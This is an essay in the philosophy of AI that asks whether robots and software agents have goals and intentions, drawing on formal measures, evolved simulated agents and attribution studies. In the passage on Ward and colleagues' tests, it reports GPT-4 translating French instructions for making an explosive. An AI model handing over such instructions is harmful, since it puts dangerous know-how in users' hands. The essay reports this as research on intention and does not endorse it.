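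The guided robot seemed a clear case of a simple machine with a goal, but here its goal-directedness depends on its engineer. This is a problem for defenders of robot intentions, and it supports sceptics who said that the aims were the designer's all along. However, a slightly better robot could pass by itself. If it could take more steps, and swapped its left and right commands whenever a step took it further from the charger, it would recover from the crossed wires after one mistake.

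### Predicting behaviour from a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from Dennett's intentional stance and proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure of how much a supposed goal helps to predict what a system does.

The first step is to write the goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Next, for every average utility that a system could achieve, one finds the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in other respects. The resulting set of policies includes both skilled and clumsy ways of pursuing the goal. Finally, one takes the policy q from this set that best predicts the system's actual decisions, and compares it with random guessing. For a single decision D with n options, made on the basis of information S,

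MEG = max E[log q(D | S)] − log(1/n),

where the maximum is over the policies in the set and E is the average over what the system actually does. With several decisions, one adds up the terms.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse can see which of two sides the cheese is on and runs towards it 80% of the time. The policy that best predicts the mouse does the same, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choices is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives log ½, or about −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. If it always ran towards the cheese, its score would be 0.69, the highest possible with two options. A mouse that always ran away would also get 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

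The robot has five options in the corridor, so the maximum score is log 5, or about 1.61. If the supposed goal is to stop at the charger, the guided robot scores 1.61. If a faulty sensor led it to the charger only four times in five, and otherwise to one of the other cells at random, it would score about 0.83. The fixed routine scores 0 because the charger's location doesn't help predict where it will go. The guided controller running on the recording also scores 0. So does the original playback on a desktop computer, since MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores 0 for a goal that its decisions can't affect.

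The score also depends on how hard the goal is to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues ran tests in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to three, the best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 16.8, though with four squares it rose slightly, to 18.9. When many policies would succeed, success is weaker evidence that a system was aiming at anything. If every cell of the corridor had a charger, all the robots would succeed and all would score 0.

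A serious limitation of the measure is that someone has to choose the goal, or at least the variables it concerns. If the goal is to stop in cell 5, wherever the charger is, the fixed routine gets the full 1.61 and the guided robot gets 0, because the guided robot ends up in each cell equally often. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system without randomness gets the maximum score if the goal can be to perform exactly the actions it performs. They therefore treat MEG as a measure of the evidence that a set of variables provides for a goal, and say that a low score doesn't show that a system has no goal.

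They also criticise the test in *Discovering Agents*, although MacDermott co-wrote that paper. Someone has to decide which variables in a model are mechanisms, and the theory doesn't settle how. For example, one can describe the causal structure of the mouse that can see the cheese with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only when they are included. MEG doesn't depend on this choice, and it comes in degrees. But a MEG score covers only the circumstances in which it was measured. The guided robot gets a perfect score in the corridor, even though it would fail if someone crossed its wires.

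### Acting when the outcome is already certain

Neither of these tests is specifically about intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) tries to define the intention with which an agent acts. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so making them grow was her intention. Under this definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided it also guaranteed that outcome.

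Under this test, an outcome is an aim rather than a side effect if the agent would have no reason to act were the outcome certain anyway. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire. He therefore intends to get the money but doesn't intend to destroy the car.

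In symbols, let π be the policy that the agent follows, π′ an alternative, U the agent's utility and Y a set of outcomes. The main condition is that

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as π would have made it].

The set Y must also be minimal, so that fixing fewer outcomes, or fixing them in fewer circumstances, would not make π′ as good. Ward and colleagues need sets because people can act for several reasons at once. For example, someone might give to charity to help people, impress her friends and pay less tax, when none of these reasons alone would have been enough. The minimality condition excludes side effects such as receiving the charity's newsletter.

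Suppose the guided robot's utility is 1 if it stops at the charger and 0 otherwise. Its average utility is 1, and the average for staying put is 0.2. If staying put were guaranteed to leave it at the charger, that average would rise to 1, so the condition holds and the robot intends to reach the charger. If the noise of its wheels also wakes a cat, guaranteeing that the cat wakes up would leave the average for staying put at 0.2, so waking the cat is not part of the robot's intention. The fixed routine has no intention to reach the charger when compared with staying put, because staying put already has the same average utility.

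These calculations assume that the robot has a utility function and a model of its surroundings. Ward and colleagues also offer a version for observers who know neither. If Γ(M) is the policy that a system adopts in environment M, it behaviourally intends Y when

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y guaranteed),

again with Y minimal. The observer guarantees the outcome and sees whether the system changes what it does. They apply this to two programs that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to collect a coin. The first program had always found the coin at the far right of the level in training. When the researchers put a coin right in front of the character, the program ignored it and carried on to the right, so it didn't intend to get the coin. The second had trained with coins in many places and stopped heading for the end once it had a coin to collect nearby.

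If someone puts the charger in cell 3, the guided robot stays where it is, while the robot with the fixed routine drives to cell 5. By the standard that Ward and colleagues apply to the video game, the guided robot intends to reach the charger. On a stricter reading, it still follows the same rule and only its action has changed. The result also depends on which outcome is considered. If the engineer guarantees a full battery by plugging in a cable, the guided robot will still drive to the charger, because its only sensor detects chargers. So it intends to reach the charger but not to charge its battery.

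The two versions disagree about the controller running on the recording. If we describe it as having a model in which the charger is in cell 5, going right is the best policy according to that model, and staying put would be as good only if it also led to the charger. In the subjective version, the controller therefore intends to reach the charger, much as the brain in the vat intended to pick an apple. In the behavioural version it doesn't, because it goes to cell 5 wherever the charger is. Ward and colleagues prove that the versions agree for a system that would choose the best policy after any change to its environment and that switches policy only for a definite gain. The controller is not such a system because it runs on the recording.

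So an exact definition doesn't by itself settle whether intention is a relation to the actual environment. Someone who thinks the recording removes the controller's intention will prefer the behavioural version, while someone who thinks it merely deceives the controller will prefer the subjective one. The subjective version also presupposes that the controller has something like beliefs and desires, which is part of what sceptics deny.

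Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural version on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. They gave it the goal of making a user say "banana". It stopped hinting if the user had already said the word, but continued if the user said "apple". In another case, it translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. A naive reading of the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have given the model information about what the instructions were for, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Adding words to a prompt to guarantee an outcome may also change other things that affect the model's behaviour.

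### A program searching five folders

A row of five folders on a disk can replace the corridor. A program starts at folder 3 and looks for a file that is equally likely to be in any of the five. One version always moves two folders to the right. Another reads an up-to-date index and moves to the folder it lists. A third is the same as the second but has an old copy of the index, from a day when the file was in folder 5. Crossing the wires now means swapping the commands for "next folder" and "previous folder".

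The results are the same in both cases:

| | Success rate | MEG for reaching the target | Changes its rule when left and right are swapped | Stays put when the target is in place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed routine | 1 in 5 | 0 | No | No |
| Guided by a sensor or current index | 5 in 5 | 1.61 | No | Yes |
| Same controller or program with a recording or old index | 1 in 5 | 0 | No | No |

The formulas contain probabilities, utilities and causal links between variables, and they work the same way whether a variable describes a wheel or a folder. A program with no connection to the robot's motors would score 0 for reaching the charger, just as a robot with no connection to the disk would score 0 for finding the file.

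The tests therefore support the relational claim in one respect, since the guided robot and the robot running on the recording score differently despite having the same code and hardware. The tests don't support the contrast claim, on which only the robot could have an intention. A defender of that claim could also require the system to have a body, but would need a reason other than these tests. The three sets of tests are also less independent than they look, because MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on all three papers.

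### The blue-minimizing robot

A thought experiment about a "blue-minimizing robot" shows how a routine can look like a goal. The robot has a camera and a laser, and its program tells it to fire at anything that looks blue. People who watch it destroy blue objects will naturally say it is trying to get rid of them. Then someone covers the camera with a lens that swaps blue and yellow. The robot now shoots yellow objects and leaves the blue ones alone. It did nothing to stop the person from fitting the lens, although a system that wanted fewer blue objects would have had a good reason to.

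Suppose that half the objects are blue and half are yellow, that every shot destroys its object, and that the goal being tested is to leave no blue object standing. Without the lens, the robot's MEG score is about 0.35, because knowing the goal is enough to predict exactly what the robot does to blue objects, but doesn't help predict what it does to yellow ones. With the lens, the score is still 0.35, because the robot now spares every blue object as reliably as it used to destroy them. If systems that do worse than chance get negative scores, adding the lens changes the score from 0.35 to −0.35, although the program is the same.

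The robot also fails the other tests, even without the lens. If someone replaced its laser with a gun that sprayed blue paint, the robot would keep firing at blue things and create more of them. If another machine were about to destroy every blue object, the robot would still fire. It doesn't adapt to the effects of its actions, so by the behavioural version of Ward's test it doesn't intend to destroy blue objects.

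One can reply that the robot is a control system like a thermostat. If someone holds a candle near a thermostat's sensor, the rest of the room gets cold, but it doesn't follow that the thermostat never had the goal of keeping the room warm. Off the wall, a thermostat is just a switch that responds to heat, but it keeps the temperature steady when connected to a boiler in an ordinary room. By the same reasoning, in its usual surroundings the robot has the goal of removing blue objects, and the lens stops it from succeeding.

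This reply fits the relational claim well, but it lets many systems count as having goals, and it doesn't always identify a single goal. If the blue objects were creatures that fed on laser light, people might take the same robot for an automatic feeder. The reply also doesn't settle how much a goal must persist when the surroundings change. A person who wanted to get rid of blue objects would take off the lens as soon as she noticed it. It wouldn't help to put an intelligent observer inside the robot that knew about the lens but couldn't control the laser, because even if the observer wanted to take off the lens, the robot would behave the same way.

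### Where the system ends

All of these tests require someone to specify which parts of the world belong to the system and which to its environment, and this choice can change the result. *Discovering Agents* gives an example from a common design for reinforcement learning, in which one component, the critic, estimates how much reward each action would bring, and another, the actor, uses those estimates to choose actions. When Kenton and colleagues describe the components separately, their method finds two agents with different goals. The critic tries to make accurate estimates, and the actor tries to do what the critic rates highly. When they leave out the separate components, the method finds one agent that pursues reward. They regard both descriptions as accurate.

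*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) generalises the point, arguing that whether a system is an agent depends on a "reference frame". This is a set of four commitments, which the paper describes as arbitrary, that an observer makes before checking whether the system has the properties of an agent. One of these properties is individuality, which requires a boundary between the system and its surroundings, and nearly all agents have several plausible boundaries. Another is being the source of one's own actions, which also depends on the choice of variables.

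In the corridor example, the system's boundary can also be drawn in several ways. The robot alone doesn't adapt to the crossed wires, but a system that includes an engineer who notices the problem and rewrites the program does. If the boundary includes both the robot and the charger, reaching the charger happens inside the system, like a person putting her hands together.

Agency could depend on a frame and still be real. A passenger's speed depends on whether one measures it relative to the train or the ground, but once that is settled, her speed is a matter of fact. Similarly, the guided robot's score of 1.61 is a matter of fact once somebody has fixed the boundary and the variables. Some boundaries are also more useful than others. One around the robot's left wheel and half the charger would allow hardly any predictions. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* is right that someone has to choose a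 frame, but "arbitrary" seems too strong a word if some choices reveal much more of a pattern than others.

A robot's casing can be a poor guide to where the agent ends, because the controller of a warehouse robot may be on a computer in another building, and one computer may control twenty robots. This weakens one possible defence of the contrast between robots and computers. A defender might argue that a robot's body provides a boundary nobody has to choose, since it has an outer surface and its parts move around together, whereas a software agent may be spread over several servers and share its memory with other programs. Followers of Maturana and Varela have a better claim to a boundary that doesn't depend on observers, because a living cell produces its own membrane. Their argument would favour organisms over both robots and software.

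### Programs and their interpreters

A related difficulty concerns the program itself. Michael Timothy Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that software has no behaviour of its own, because what it does depends on the hardware that interprets it. He writes this informally as

f₃(f₂(f₁)),

where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the interpreter and f₃ is the world in which the system pursues its goals, including any body it has. How well the system does depends on f₂(f₁), so a claim about f₁ alone is incomplete.

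Bennett's main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns by favouring short programs that fit its observations. Researchers once thought it set an upper limit on intelligence. But the length of a program depends on which universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) is used to measure it. If AIXI only had to predict a sequence of digits, changing the machine would add at most a fixed number of errors. When its actions also affect what it observes next, the choice of machine can matter a great deal, and earlier work that he cites shows that the proofs of AIXI's superiority then fail.

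Bennett thinks people now imagine software acting on the world through hardware, much as Descartes thought a mind acted on a body through the pineal gland. He calls this mistake "computational dualism" and replies that "software is nothing more than the configuration of hardware".

The crossed wires show the same dependence on a small scale. If the engineer moves the guided controller's code to a robot that interprets "right" as "left", its success rate drops from 5 in 5 to 1 in 5. The same happens to the file-searching program if the new computer lists the folders in reverse order. People can usually ignore the interpreter because a program comes with a specification of what its commands mean, and any computer that follows the specification will produce the same outputs from the same inputs. A computer that reads the commands differently is running the program wrongly. But the specification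 is separate from the code, so the goal still isn't in the code alone.

Bennett's own formalism does not separate the agent from its environment. He starts from possible states of the whole environment and treats a statement as the set of states in which it is true. A task consists of inputs, which are incomplete descriptions, and correct outputs, which are acceptable ways of completing them. In a simplified version of the corridor, the inputs are the five possible locations of the charger. Each can be completed in five ways, one for each cell where the robot could stop. Five of these 25 combinations are correct. A policy is a constraint on the combinations. "The robot stops where the charger is" allows only the five correct ones, so it is a correct policy. "The robot stops in cell 5" also allows five combinations, but only one of them is correct.

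This definition is about as relational as one could be, since the policy is a fact about the robot and the charger together. But Bennett says that "goal directed" here means only that some outputs are correct and others aren't, and that this is arbitrary. He doesn't try to explain what makes an output correct for the robot itself, which was the question raised by critics who thought the robot's aims belonged to its designer.

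His argument also gives robots no advantage. If software is a configuration of hardware, every running program is a physical thing in a physical environment. A software agent, unlike a program that nobody is running, has an interpreter.

### Whether a system that passes has an intention

Ward and colleagues distinguish their notion of intention from doing something intentionally, intending to do something in the future, and having intentional mental states. They warn that the behavioural version could apply to any system that adapts its behaviour, and say it is more appropriate for systems that more closely resemble rational agents. The program that moves old files off a disk until enough space is free would pass this behavioural test, because it wouldn't move any if there were already enough space. Anyone who thinks the program has no intentions must regard the test as insufficient.

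The tests also give little information about how a system produces its behaviour. If a man inside the guided robot followed written rules quickly and without mistakes, the robot's MEG would still be 1.61. A huge table that listed the right response to every situation, including situations with crossed wires, would pass as easily as a controller that worked out the response. Philosophers who think that intention requires a certain kind of internal organisation won't be satisfied with such tests. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that examining how a neural network works might reveal its goals more reliably than watching what it does, although they think examining it is harder for now.

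On the other hand, the subjective version of Ward's definition handles some cases that matter to philosophers of action. In one, Louis wants to kill his uncle. On the way to his uncle's house he is so nervous that he loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Ward and colleagues say that Louis didn't intend this death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Like Anscombe, they make intention depend on how the agent sees the situation. But this result depends on starting from the agent's own model of the world, and an observer who knew only how Louis's movements affected the pedestrian couldn't reach the same conclusion.

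Plans for later also require looking beyond a robot's present interaction with its environment. Ward and colleagues think their definition captures commitment because it concerns the policy an agent chooses, and a policy covers future decisions. A robot waiting at noon to go to its charger at six has a different policy from an idle robot with no such plan. If suitably designed, it would drop the plan if it were certain to be at the charger by six anyway. The definition can therefore treat it as already intending to go. For Bratman, though, a commitment also resists reconsideration and prompts further reasoning about how to carry it out, and a timer that simply starts the motors at six does neither.

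## Experiments with robots and with the people who watch them

Researchers have given one controller two different bodies and reversed what a robot sees, mostly in simulation, where philosophers could only imagine doing so. The results help show how much of a machine's behaviour comes from its controller alone. Other researchers have asked people what they expect a person, a computer or a robot to do. Their results concern what observers attribute to a machine, which may not match what it has.

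### One network with two bodies

Izquierdo and Bührmann (2008), in *Analysis of a Dynamical Recurrent Neural Network*, evolved a single neural network for both walking and chemotaxis (steering by the concentration of a chemical). To evolve a network, a program scores many candidates on a task, makes slightly altered copies of the better ones and repeats. The network produced one behaviour or the other depending on which body it controlled. Similarly, the same neurons in some crustacean circuits can produce different feeding movements with the help of feedback from the body.

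The same neural network can control both walking and following a chemical, and nobody could tell from the network alone which it was controlling. Dennett made a similar point about the mechanism of a thermostat. Williams and Beer (2013), in *Environmental Feedback Drives Multiple Behaviors from the Same Neural Circuit*, trace this kind of flexibility to feedback from the environment.

But both of the network's bodies were simulated. Each was a set of equations that turned the network's outputs into its next inputs. Changing the body changed that feedback, but a program could also get different feedback by moving from a file system to a website. The experiment therefore supports the idea that behaviour depends on a relation to an environment, but not that the relation requires a physical body.

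Physical robots can also organise their movements through their surroundings. *The implications of embodiment for behavior and cognition* (2012) describes how insects coordinate their legs through the body and the ground, without a central controller. Each leg has its own largely independent neural circuit. When one leg pushes the body forward, it pulls the other legs forward and bends or stretches their joints, and their circuits respond. Engineers used this principle in WalkNet, a neural network that can control a six-legged robot.

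Coordinating steps is different from intending to go somewhere, though. A woman takes much the same steps whether she is walking to the post office or the bank, and her feet adjust to the pavement without her thinking. Adams and Aizawa could accept this account of the insect's legs and still say that the woman's destination depends on a state of her brain. A better test would use a machine that has to bring about one outcome rather than another.

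### An agent that catches circles

Beer (2003), in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, studied an agent that had to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. The agent, its body and the objects existed only in simulation. The agent could move left and right, and it sensed objects along seven rays, with closer objects producing stronger signals. Seven sensory neurons passed these signals to five other neurons, which drove two motor neurons.

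Each neuron followed an equation of the form

τᵢ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σ wⱼᵢ oⱼ + Iᵢ.

Here sᵢ is the neuron's state, oⱼ is the output of neuron j, wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from j to i, and Iᵢ is the signal from a ray, if the neuron receives one. A neuron with a large τᵢ responds slowly, so the network's state depends partly on what the rays detected earlier. The signals depend on the object's position relative to the agent, and the motors keep changing that position. Beer therefore needed sixteen linked equations, fourteen for the neurons and two for the object's relative position.

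Agents scored higher the closer they ended up to circles and the farther they ended up from diamonds. Seven of fourteen evolutionary runs produced an agent that averaged more than 90%. The best agent averaged about 97% when Beer tested it on 10,000 objects with random starting positions. It first moved under the object, then swept from side to side, then settled under a circle or moved away from a diamond. The shapes would have been hard to tell apart from a single early snapshot, and Beer thinks the sweeping probably accentuated the small differences between them.

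When Beer held objects still at a distance of 75 units, the agent moved under circles and away from diamonds. At 50 units it did the opposite. This reversal wouldn't normally happen during a fall, because the agent would already have caught or avoided the object before it got that close. So the agent catches circles because its own movements and the object's fall normally happen in a certain order, not because its network contains a general rule to approach them.

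Beer also swapped one shape for the other in mid-fall, to find out when the agent committed to catching or avoiding. He found no single moment after which a swap stopped affecting the outcome. A swap might make no difference at one point but change the outcome a little later. Beer concluded that the decision was "repeatedly made and unmade", and that it makes little sense to say the agent had decided before it acted.

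The swaps don't quite establish this. A woman who has decided to catch a falling apple will pull her hands away if it turns into a knife, but that doesn't mean she hadn't decided to catch it. The swaps show when new information could still change the outcome, but not whether the agent had already decided. If Beer is right about his agent, though, it has nothing like the commitments that interested Bratman, which resist reconsideration.

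Beer also holds that behaviour can't properly be attributed to the brain, body or environment alone. He adopted this view as a framework before he analysed the agent, so the analysis illustrates it but doesn't prove it. He also studied the network's contribution separately, by working out how the agent would eventually move if an object stayed fixed at each position. As with the charger robot, playing back the recorded signals would produce the same commands but wouldn't explain why the signals had arrived in that order.

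In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, Clark called Beer's analysis "a tour de force of detailed dynamical modeling". He noted that Beer also wanted to explain behaviour that seems to call for the more traditional approach of breaking a problem into parts. Catching circles is a modest example of such behaviour because the object is present throughout, whereas someone who plans to plant an orchard next year has no orchard to interact with.

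### Robots with inverted vision

In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*, Di Paolo (2000) evolved simulated robots that moved towards one light after another. He then inverted their vision, so that a light on the left appeared on the right. Santos, Husbands and Froese explain in *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions* (2010) that he was modelling an experiment from the 1960s in which a person adapted to wearing spectacles that distorted vision.

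The robots' neurons had a normal range of activity. When a neuron left this range, its connections began to change. The robots had evolved only with normal vision, and selection had favored those that reached lights and kept their neurons within range.

After the inversion, the robots could no longer find the lights. In most cases their neurons' activity also left its normal range, which set off changes in their connections. After long periods of failure, the robots adapted and began to reach the lights again. They also eventually recovered from drastic changes to the strength of their sensors and motors. Di Paolo described these results as promising but preliminary.

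These robots adapted to an inversion, which the guided robot in the corridor could not do when someone crossed its wires. But the activity of their neurons set off the changes, not their failure to reach a light. If an inversion left a robot's neurons within range, nothing in this design would prompt the robot to change, however far it was from the light. One might therefore say that the robot's real aim was to keep its neurons within range.

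One possible reply is that an internal signal can help a creature pursue something outside it, as hunger does. Hunger usually prompts an animal to eat when it needs food, and an animal that lost its appetite might starve, yet nobody concludes that animals only want to get rid of hunger. Whether the robot's neurons work this way depends on how reliably they leave their range when the robot is failing.

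Santos and colleagues built a version with only three neurons. They swapped the simulated robot's two light sensors every 250 seconds over a simulated lifetime of 15,000 seconds. After the first swap, the robot mostly turned on the spot. Its performance with swapped sensors improved over roughly the first 10,000 seconds, and it could then reach the light with the sensors either way round.

Their scoring makes this recovery less impressive than Di Paolo's. It rewarded a robot for failing to reach the light with swapped sensors during the first half of its life, and for reaching it with them during the second half. Evolution therefore selected for the whole sequence of failure and recovery, whereas Di Paolo's robots recovered from a disruption that had played no part in their evolution.

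Santos and colleagues also found that the robot reached the light throughout its life when its sensors were the normal way round, but the network activity behind this behaviour changed as the robot adapted to swapped sensors. An engineer who had identified the goal of reaching the light with the original pattern of activity would have to say that the robot had lost that goal, even though it was still reaching lights.

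In *Evolving robust robots using homeostatic oscillators*, Di Paolo simulated another robot, whose neurons kept the same average activity whatever its sensors detected, so a neuron's activity couldn't directly indicate where the light was. The robot found the light because its interaction with its surroundings kept altering the neurons' oscillations. A believer in mental representations could still look for information about the light in the pattern of those oscillations.

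Iizuka and Di Paolo came closer to intention by modelling preference. They started from the idea that a preference constrains behaviour and behaviour shapes it, but that it is "not located anywhere in the agent's cognitive architecture". Their simulated agent could approach lights in two ways, and its network had two separate regions of stable activity. Evolution linked each region to one behaviour.

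The model shows how an agent might have a preference without storing it as an entry in memory. But the stable regions are properties of the network, so the preference still depends partly on what is inside the agent. Preferring something also differs from intending it, as Bratman's example of the two holiday destinations shows.

Di Paolo called his agents robots, but none of them had a physical body. Anyone who takes recovery from inverted vision as a sign of intention should therefore accept it as a sign in software agents too. A physical robot with the same controller would recover for the same reasons, and those reasons don't depend on what the robot is made of. This counts against the objection that the simulations merely predict what physical robots would do, as a weather simulation predicts rain.

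### A second brick on the conveyor belt

Kopp and Gärdenfors (2001), in *Attention as a Minimal Criterion of Intentionality in Robots*, worked with R1, a robot Kopp had built at Lund University in Sweden to pick up objects such as Lego bricks from a moving conveyor belt. R1 had an arm that moved from side to side, a gripper that it could lower and rotate, and two cameras. One camera had a wide view of the belt, and the other, next to the gripper, covered only a small area.

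Two separate vision systems controlled the robot. When the first detected a brick, it moved the arm until the brick was in view of the second system's camera. The second system compared the brick with stored views, each paired with a response, such as turning the gripper by a certain angle. Once the brick was close and the gripper was at the right angle, another stored response made the robot grasp it. The first system affected the second by changing what its camera could see, and the two exchanged no signals about the brick.

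R1 grasped single bricks in what Kopp and Gärdenfors call a satisfactory number of cases, although they gave it no advance information about a brick's speed, position or angle. It looked especially purposeful when someone moved the brick and the arm followed. But with two bricks on the belt, the robot often failed to grasp either. It seemed to switch between them at random, and nothing in its rules made it stay with one brick long enough to pick it up.

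Kopp and Gärdenfors concluded that R1's behaviour was only "quasi-intentional" and that a robot needs at least the ability to pay attention. They proposed that an attentive robot must be able to

- identify relevant objects in the scene;
- select one of them;
- direct its sensors towards that object;
- maintain its focus on it.

They think a robot can do this only if it represents the object in a way that ties together different views of it. The robot could then expect a brick to go on existing while something blocked the camera. They compare a cat, which waits outside a mousehole for a mouse it can no longer see, with a snake. The snake strikes at a mouse by sight or heat, follows it by smell and then finds its head by touch, but apparently never combines what these senses detect into a single representation of a mouse. They guess that a second mouse would confuse the snake as the second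 brick confused R1, but say they have no evidence for this.

Requiring attention is reasonable, because a robot that drove back and forth between two chargers until its battery died would be a poor example of a machine that intends to charge. Selecting one brick and staying with it is also a small commitment, and Kopp and Gärdenfors point out that their conditions fit the account of intention as choice with commitment by the computer scientists Cohen and Levesque.

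It is less clear that attention is enough. An engineer might fix R1 by having it store the position of the nearest brick, update this as the belt moved, and ignore other bricks until it had finished with that one. R1 would then arguably meet all four conditions, with only a few more numbers in its memory. Attention can also occur without an intention to do anything further. Someone may watch a wasp without having decided what to do about it. Kopp and Gärdenfors call attention a minimal form of both intentionality and intention, but the case for intentionality is stronger.

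They add that a system's motivation, or what it values, should determine what it attends to. One of their examples is a robot car that collected balls of different colours and could drop one to fetch another of higher value. They thought it approached the intentional level. Its programmers had set the values, though, so one can again object that the aims were the designers'.

R1 had a body and interacted with its environment, so it counts against the view that these are enough for intention. But its failure with two bricks was a failure to deal with its surroundings, which could be discovered without looking inside it. A defender of the relational claim can say that R1 lacked the right relation to the belt because it could cope with only a narrow range of situations. Kopp and Gärdenfors also rely on knowing that R1 had no representation of a goal, so on their view it would have had no intentions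 even if nobody had ever put a second brick on the belt.

The attention criterion doesn't favour robots over software either. A software agent in a simulated room could point a virtual camera at one of several simulated bricks and follow it while the others moved.

### What people expect of a person, a computer and a robot

People who saw R1 with a single brick might well have said that it was trying to pick it up. In *Thinking About Thinking in Computers, Robots, and People*, Levin, Saylor and colleagues tested whether people think about robots the way they think about other people or the way they think about computers.

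In the first experiment, 23 students read about invented properties of either a man named John or a Dell computer. Some of the properties were what Levin and colleagues called intentional. For example, John's brain might use an "M-rule" to predict what someone would do next from that person's preferences. Other mental properties concerned things like memory capacity and didn't involve anyone's beliefs or goals. The students then judged whether other things would have the same property. When they had learned about John, they extended his properties at these rates:

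| | Intentional mental properties | Other mental properties |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 52% | 52% |
| Robot | 39% | 45% |
| Computer | 39% | 64% |
| Thermostat | 20% | 9% |

Only the computer's two rates differed significantly. The students were willing to suppose that it might store information as John does, but less willing to suppose that it might reason about people as he does. They extended the intentional properties to the robot exactly as often as to the computer. They were also more likely to extend a mental property to the robot if they had learned it about the computer than if they had learned it about John. (The overall rate that Levin and colleagues give for properties extended from John to the robot is 37%, which doesn't fit the two rates in the table, so one of these figures may be wrong.)

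In the second experiment, 33 people predicted what a person, a computer or a robot would do in six situations. In one, the person, computer or robot reached for the same object twice, and then someone swapped the positions of that object and another. Participants predicted whether it would reach for the same object in its new place or for the other object in the old place. In another situation, it had copied a person who threw balls into a basket, and then the person missed. Participants predicted whether it would copy the miss or get the ball into the basket. Levin and colleagues counted a prediction as intentional if it followed the apparent goal.

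Participants gave intentional predictions 59% of the time for the person, 45% for the robot and 38% for the computer. The difference between the person and the computer was statistically significant, but the robot didn't differ significantly from either. Although the robot's average was between the other two, its result was never between theirs in any single situation. In some situations, participants gave it fewer intentional predictions than the computer, and in others more than the person. Levin and colleagues suggest that people may have worked out what to expect from the robot case by case.

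With only ten to twelve people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the robot and the computer. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret. The "computer" was a vision system with a camera and a vacuum-operated lifting device. It could sense and move physical objects, so by Brooks's standard it was also a robot. The machine that Levin and colleagues called a robot had a head, arms and legs. They described it and the person in intentional language, but used more mechanical language for the computer. Both machines had bodies, so the experiment compared a humanlike machine with a less humanlike one and didn't test the effect of having a body.

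A fairer comparison would describe one controller in the same words to everyone. Some participants would watch it steer a physical robot, others would watch it steer a simulated robot on a screen, and a third group would watch the playback. If the first two groups ascribed intentions equally often, the physical body would not explain their judgments. There is some reason to expect this result, since the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found in 1944 that people readily ascribe mental states to animated geometric figures.

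### Ascribing an intention and having one

People in such an experiment could be wrong about the mental states they ascribed to the machines. In *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, Thellman and Ziemke (2019) separate four questions that researchers had often confused: whether robots have minds, whether people think they do, what mental states people ascribe to them, and whether ascribing mental states to a robot helps people predict its behaviour.

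Someone may describe a robot's behaviour in mental terms and then deny that it has a mind when asked directly. Similarly, people who watch Donald Duck chase two chipmunks that are stealing his popcorn explain his behaviour by his anger, but don't believe that a drawing is angry. The wording of a question can also affect the answer. In a study that Thellman and Ziemke mention, people could say either that a robot "identified" the location of a box or that it "knew" the location, and they tended to avoid the mental term "knew".

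If most people say that the charger robot intends to reach its charger, this is mainly evidence of how they talk about robots. It would be evidence of an intention only if people were more likely to say it when an intention was present. R1 is a reason to doubt that they are, because it produced a strong impression of purpose that depended on there being only one brick. If observers can be this wrong about a simple machine on a conveyor belt, their agreement about a more complex one shouldn't be treated as strong evidence that it has intentions.

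Ascriptions matter more if Dennett is right that to be a believer is to be predictable from the intentional stance. But he is interested in whether the predictions succeed, however many people make them. The percentages from Levin and colleagues wouldn't settle the matter for him, because nobody checked the predictions against what an actual computer or robot did. Thellman and Ziemke made a similar point about the research in general in 2019, when they thought that researchers had hardly begun to study whether adopting the intentional stance helps people predict what a robot will do. For example, the questionnaire that Marchesi and colleagues developed about the humanoid robot iCub assesses whether people adopt the stance towards robots, but not whether it improves their predictions.

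One recommended test is the false-belief task, which psychologists use with children. Suppose a robot detects its charger by the window and then goes into another room. While it is away, someone moves the charger to the door. An observer who saw this has to predict where the robot will go when its battery runs low. She will say the door if she thinks only about where the charger is, and the window if she thinks about where the robot takes it to be. The experimenter can then let the robot go and see which prediction was right.

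If the robot went to the window, and similar predictions kept succeeding across many different situations, Dennett would have reason to say that the robot had beliefs and wanted to reach the charger. A critic such as Searle could accept every result and still say that the robot only behaved as if it had beliefs and desires. Thellman and Ziemke note that one can also accept Dennett's account of how people predict behaviour without accepting his view of what mental states are. What people attribute to the robot would matter most if having intentions required someone to actually attribute them, or if, as some roboticists think, purposes exist only in the eyes of an observer. A robot could then gain or lose intentions because the people around it changed their minds.

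On Dennett's view, the false-belief task could also provide evidence about software. An experimenter could move a simulated charger while the controller's simulated robot was in another room, and an observer could predict the robot's route in the same way. Her predictions about the playback would fail once she expected it to have noticed a change that was not in the log.

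## Robots and software agents now in use

R1 and Di Paolo's simulated robots had controllers designed or artificially evolved for one kind of task. Many robots now run on models that can also answer questions, write code or operate websites, so researchers can compare nearly the same model with and without a body.

### From camera images to movements

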